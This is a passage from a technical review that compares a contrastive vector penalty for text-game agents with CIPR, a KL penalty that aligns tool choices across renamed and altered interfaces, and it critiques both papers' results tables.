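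The loss directly rewards bringing matching vectors together, so a higher Inter mostly confirms that the optimisation worked and is weak evidence that the agent understands the prompts better. The multi-prompt agents showed that an agent can succeed without aligned vectors. Similarity between $P_4$ and the other formulations would be more informative, because the loss never acts on it, but Aissi and colleagues do not report it.

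The detailed figures for the 78-million-parameter model also make a simple link between vectors and success doubtful:

| Similarity, 78M model | Trained on $P_0$ | $P_0$ with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Different states, both in $P_0$ | 0.987 | 0.938 |
| Different states, both in $P_1$ | 0.988 | 0.834 |
| Different states, both in $P_2$ | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Different states, both in $P_3$ | 0.992 | 0.858 |
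| Same state, $P_0$ and $P_1$ | 0.388 | 0.853 |
| Same state, $P_0$ and $P_2$ | 0.310 | 0.726 |
| Same state, $P_0$ and $P_3$ | 0.448 | 0.823 |

Under $P_2$, the vectors for different states point in almost the same direction even with the penalty. They have moved towards the $P_0$ vectors as a group but cannot match them closely state by state. Yet the agent plays well under $P_2$. Its mean success rate over four formulations is 94 per cent, so its rate under each must be at least 76 per cent. It presumably gets most of its information about the state from the vectors of other tokens, which the penalty affects only indirectly.

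### Answering questions about the household

Aissi and colleagues also gave the penalised model their multiple-choice and counting questions about household objects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Choosing an object | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 8.8 |
| PPO on $P_0$ | 49.0 | 13.4 |
| PPO on $P_0$ to $P_3$ | 50.2 | 25.3 |
| PPO on $P_0$ with penalty | 63.2 | 51.6 |

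The penalised model significantly outperformed each of the others on both sets (p < 0.05). Aissi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned more about the household.

The counting result may again reflect better handling of an unfamiliar question format. Before training, the model answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, so it may often have failed to give a usable number. The published example of a counting question does not ask for a number, so the test's exact wording is unclear. Knowing the share of answers that contained a number would help to separate gains in knowledge from gains in handling the format.

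The improvement in choosing objects fits the paper's explanation better, since knowing what belongs with what is useful in the game. But PPO on $P_0$ alone hardly changed that score, although the agent had learned to put objects in their places. The agent's use of this knowledge may have depended on the game prompt until the penalty reduced that dependence.

### Comparing equivalent actions

Tajdini and colleagues' method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), compares which tool the model chooses under two interfaces, whatever the tool is called in each. Renaming a tool changes the wording of the correct response, so a loss that required the same output under both interfaces would penalise the right answer. This problem does not arise in the text games.

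First, the trainer replaces all tool and argument names with neutral ones. For example, forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The descriptions and argument types stay the same, so the model has to read them to find the right tool. Hammer's function masking does something similar in training. CIPR also replaces the names when the agent is in use, through an adapter that gives the model neutral names and translates its calls back.

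Next, the trainer makes an altered copy of each interface but leaves the user's request unchanged. In the copy, it adds a degraded version of every tool. This version either has a description that marks it as worse, such as deprecated or slower, or has an unrelated argument in place of one the task needs. The trainer then gives all the tools new neutral names and shuffles their order and the order of their arguments. For example, function_01 might become function_42, and its degraded version might be named function_73. Because the trainer made these changes, it can match each tool in one interface to its counterpart in the other.

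The third step turns the model's token probabilities into probabilities of actions. An action is either a call to one of the available tools or a reply without a call. Suppose the model begins a call with probability 0.9 and gives the names of the two available tools probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The action probabilities are therefore 0.675 and 0.225 for the two tools and 0.1 for no call.

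The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities $p$ under the altered interface and $q$ under the neutral one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

If the model chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) under the altered interface and (0.9, 0.1) under the neutral one, the penalty is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 \text{ nats},$$

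where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The trainer treats $q$ as fixed during the update, so the choices under the altered interface move towards those under the neutral one.

A twin exists only in the altered interface, so its probability in $q$ is zero and the logarithm would be infinite. Tajdini and colleagues therefore replace the zero with a tiny constant, $10^{-12}$. If the model gives the right tool probability 0.95 and its twin 0.05, the penalty is about 1.2 nats, nearly four times that in the previous example. The method thus discourages even occasional calls to a twin.

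### Two ways to make the comparison

CIPR uses the divergence in two terms. The first, the rescoring term, keeps the model's reasoning fixed. The trainer takes a response that the model wrote under the neutral interface, changes the tool names throughout the prompt and response, and compares the action probabilities of the two versions at every point where the model decides whether to call a tool. This comparison leaves out the twins. The model doesn't need to generate new text, because the trainer only computes probabilities for the existing response.

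Fixed reasoning is unsuitable when the set of tools changes. A model given two forecast tools should compare them, but a response written when there was only one would contain no comparison. For the second term, the rollout term, the model therefore writes four responses under each interface. The term averages the action probabilities over each group of four and compares the two averages. This requires an extra group of responses for every training prompt.

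Both terms are added to the GRPO loss with small weights, 0.02 and 0.005. GRPO still rewards correct calls under both interfaces, which is necessary because a model that made the same mistake under both would receive no penalty. The comparison also covers only the choice of tool, so only the reward trains the arguments.

### How much the action penalty adds

Tajdini and colleagues tested their models on 13 kinds of alteration absent from training. These fall into three groups: typing errors and distracting tools, cheaper or faster tools when the user asks for them, and the same tools when the user states no preference. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the original requests and the mean over the three groups.

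| Training and names at test | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, altered | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, original names | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Standard GRPO, neutral names | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Multi-interface GRPO, neutral names | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Multi-interface GRPO with penalty, neutral names | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

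CIPR raised accuracy on altered interfaces by 15.5 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger one. Most of this gain came from training on both interfaces, which gave 13.6 and 3.3 points without the penalty. Adding the penalty gave another 1.9 and 1.0. Showing neutral names to the ordinary GRPO agent raised the smaller model's accuracy by 8.9 points but lowered the larger model's by 3, so neutral names alone are not a reliable remedy.

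The result for each configuration comes from a single training run. Another run with the same setup could easily differ by a point or two, which is as much as the penalty adds.

The "held-out" test alterations also partly overlap with training. Some of the degraded twins are described as slower, and calling a twin counts as wrong, so training rewards avoiding tools described as slow, although Tajdini and colleagues say it never rewards a preference for cheaper or faster tools. Consistent with this, the penalty's benefit in Qwen2.5-3B averages 4.1 points on the tests that involve speed and only 0.7 on those that involve cost. In Qwen3.5-4B, the benefit is 1.4 points on both, so the overlap cannot account for all of the gain.

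When the user stated no preference, the full method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's calls to the more expensive or slower tool by almost 25 percentage points compared with standard GRPO under neutral names. Errors in the arguments hardly changed, as expected, because the penalty ignores them. But the model also failed to call any tool in 388 more of the 30,012 tests. In one, it described two tools for changing a burger order, recommended the cheaper one and asked whether to proceed. This counts as a failure, though it is a reasonable reply to a user who has asked for a description of the tools. The example also points to a weakness in the penalty, since a model can make its choices agree by calling no tool under either interface.

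### The altered copy determines what the penalty can remove

Tajdini and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-3B experiment with simpler altered copies. They tested whether a model chose the cheaper or faster tool when the user asked for it. The last two columns show the penalised model's accuracy for each order of the two equivalent tools in the list.

| Altered copy in training | Without penalty | With penalty | Right tool first | Costlier or slower tool first |
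|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins for every tool, shuffled | 51.7 | 53.7 | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| Shuffled, no twins | 47.5 | 48.1 | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| One similar tool added | 44.1 | 43.7 | 70.8 | 16.5 |

With a single added tool, the model chose largely by position, and the penalty did nothing to stop it. The penalty can only discourage cues that differ between the twins, because a policy that relies on a cue with the same value in both behaves the same way in both and is not penalised. Whoever designs the twins therefore has to anticipate the shortcuts, much as in multi-prompt training. The twins contributed more than the penalty, since removing them lowered the score by 5.6 points and removing the penalty lowered it by 2.0.

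The penalised model also needs neutral names at test time. In the tests with the right tool first, it scored 60.5 per cent with neutral names but 28.7 per cent with the original ones, which give the costlier or slower tool the familiar name. The agent trained with standard GRPO scored 59.7 and 29.6 per cent. A familiar name therefore misleads the penalised model just as easily, and the adapter protects it by removing the name. The penalised model's advantage over standard GRPO is in the tests with the costlier or slower tool first, where it scored 46.9 per cent against 32.4.

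### Repairing an agent trained by imitation

A version of CIPR can also repair an existing agent without new episodes. Tajdini and colleagues took AgentLM-7B, one of the agents whose WebShop scores collapsed in Gu and colleagues' renaming tests. They trained a copy to act under neutral names the way AgentLM-7B acted under the original ones, and added the rescoring term.

Before the repair, renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" reduced the released agent's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. After the repair, the agent earned 76.0 with these synonyms and 81.0 with neutral names. It earned zero both before and after the repair when the original names were swapped, so that "search" meant click and vice versa.

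The repair shows that a model can stop depending on particular action names without losing the skill, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Imitating the original agent under neutral names could have achieved much of this by itself, and Tajdini and colleagues report no run with imitation alone. The released agent also earned 75.7 behind the adapter without further training, which is surprising because the same model scored only 2.4 when Gu and colleagues replaced its action names with symbols. The two studies probably present the neutral names differently, and this may matter as much as the names' lack of meaning.

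### Weaker results on longer tasks and corrupted names

Single tool calls are the most favourable case for CIPR. Tajdini and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-4B on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where the agent makes many calls in one conversation. The table gives average reward on a scale of 0 to 100, with the results for altered prompts averaged over the three groups.

| Training | Airline, original | Airline, altered | Shop, original | Shop, altered |
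|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 71.2 | 65.3 | 59.2 |
| Standard GRPO | 76.0 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Multi-interface GRPO | 74.0 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
| Multi-interface GRPO with penalty | 68.0 | 71.9 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

The penalised model has the smallest gap between original and altered interfaces because it does worse on the original interface. Tajdini and colleagues report the small gap as a success. In the shop, the penalised model earned less than standard GRPO under every condition, and less than the untrained model on average. The margins of error on the original scores are wide, at 12 to 14 points for the airline and 4 to 11 for the shop, so no single comparison is conclusive. On these figures, a developer would still prefer the agent trained with standard GRPO.

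The neutral names may be the cause, since the untrained and standard models received the original names in these tests and the other two did not. In a long conversation, an agent keeping track of function_03 and function_11 has no ordinary names to remind it what each function does. Running the standard GRPO agent behind the adapter on the same tasks would test this explanation.

Multi-interface training also did worse with the penalty than without it on RoTBench, a benchmark that corrupts the names of tools and parameters. With neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 39.7 per cent on the corrupted items with the penalty and 49.0 without it. With original names, it scored 43.3 and 45.6. The 9-point loss with neutral names is larger than any benefit from the penalty in the main experiment, and it occurred on the kind of change that the method should handle best. The smaller model scored about the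 same with and without the penalty.

### Penalising vectors or choices

The two penalties suit different kinds of prompt change. In the text games, all four formulations offer the same actions under the same names, so the correct answer is the same for every wording and identical vectors do no harm. Renaming the actions can change the correct answer. Suppose the goal in the corridor game is on the left and the two prompts contain opposite declarations, so that the correct word is "pim" under one and "tov" under the other. A model that chose its word from a vector identical for both prompts would output the same word twice, as policy B does, and walk the wrong way under one of them. At its limit, a penalty on the vectors would remove the information in the declaration from them.

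A penalty on choices avoids this because it compares directions instead of words. Policy A goes left under both declarations and receives no penalty. Policy B goes left under one and right under the other, and receives a penalty of about 27.6 nats with a floor of $10^{-12}$. The penalty therefore separates A from B even if the reversed declaration earns no reward, but it does not separate A from C, which has memorised both declarations and also goes left each time.

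Similar choices are also the developer's goal, while similar vectors are only a possible means to it. The results under $P_2$ suggest that an agent can succeed even when the penalised vector contains little information about the state. Similar vectors can also lead to different actions, since later layers may amplify a small difference between them. However, comparing choices requires the trainer to know which actions are equivalent, whereas the vector penalty requires only two descriptions of the same state. Identifying equivalent actions is easy when the trainer has renamed a list of tools, but Tajdini and colleagues expect it to be harder for actions such as edits to a program.

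In the text games, the trainer could compare the agent's choices across prompts with little extra computation, because the agent already computes a probability for every listed action and the actions have the same names in all four formulations. Neither group tested the other's penalty, and their gains are not directly comparable. Tajdini and colleagues add their penalty to multi-interface training and keep everything else the same, so their gain of one or two points is the effect of the penalty alone. Aissi and colleagues compare an agent that plays only under $P_0$, with a penalty, to one that divides its episodes among four formulations, without a penalty. Their gain of 6 to 15 points under $P_4$ therefore includes the effect of concentrating the reward on one prompt. Training on all four formulations with the contrastive loss would separate the two effects, and their loss allows this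 because the prompts for the reward and the penalty can be chosen independently.
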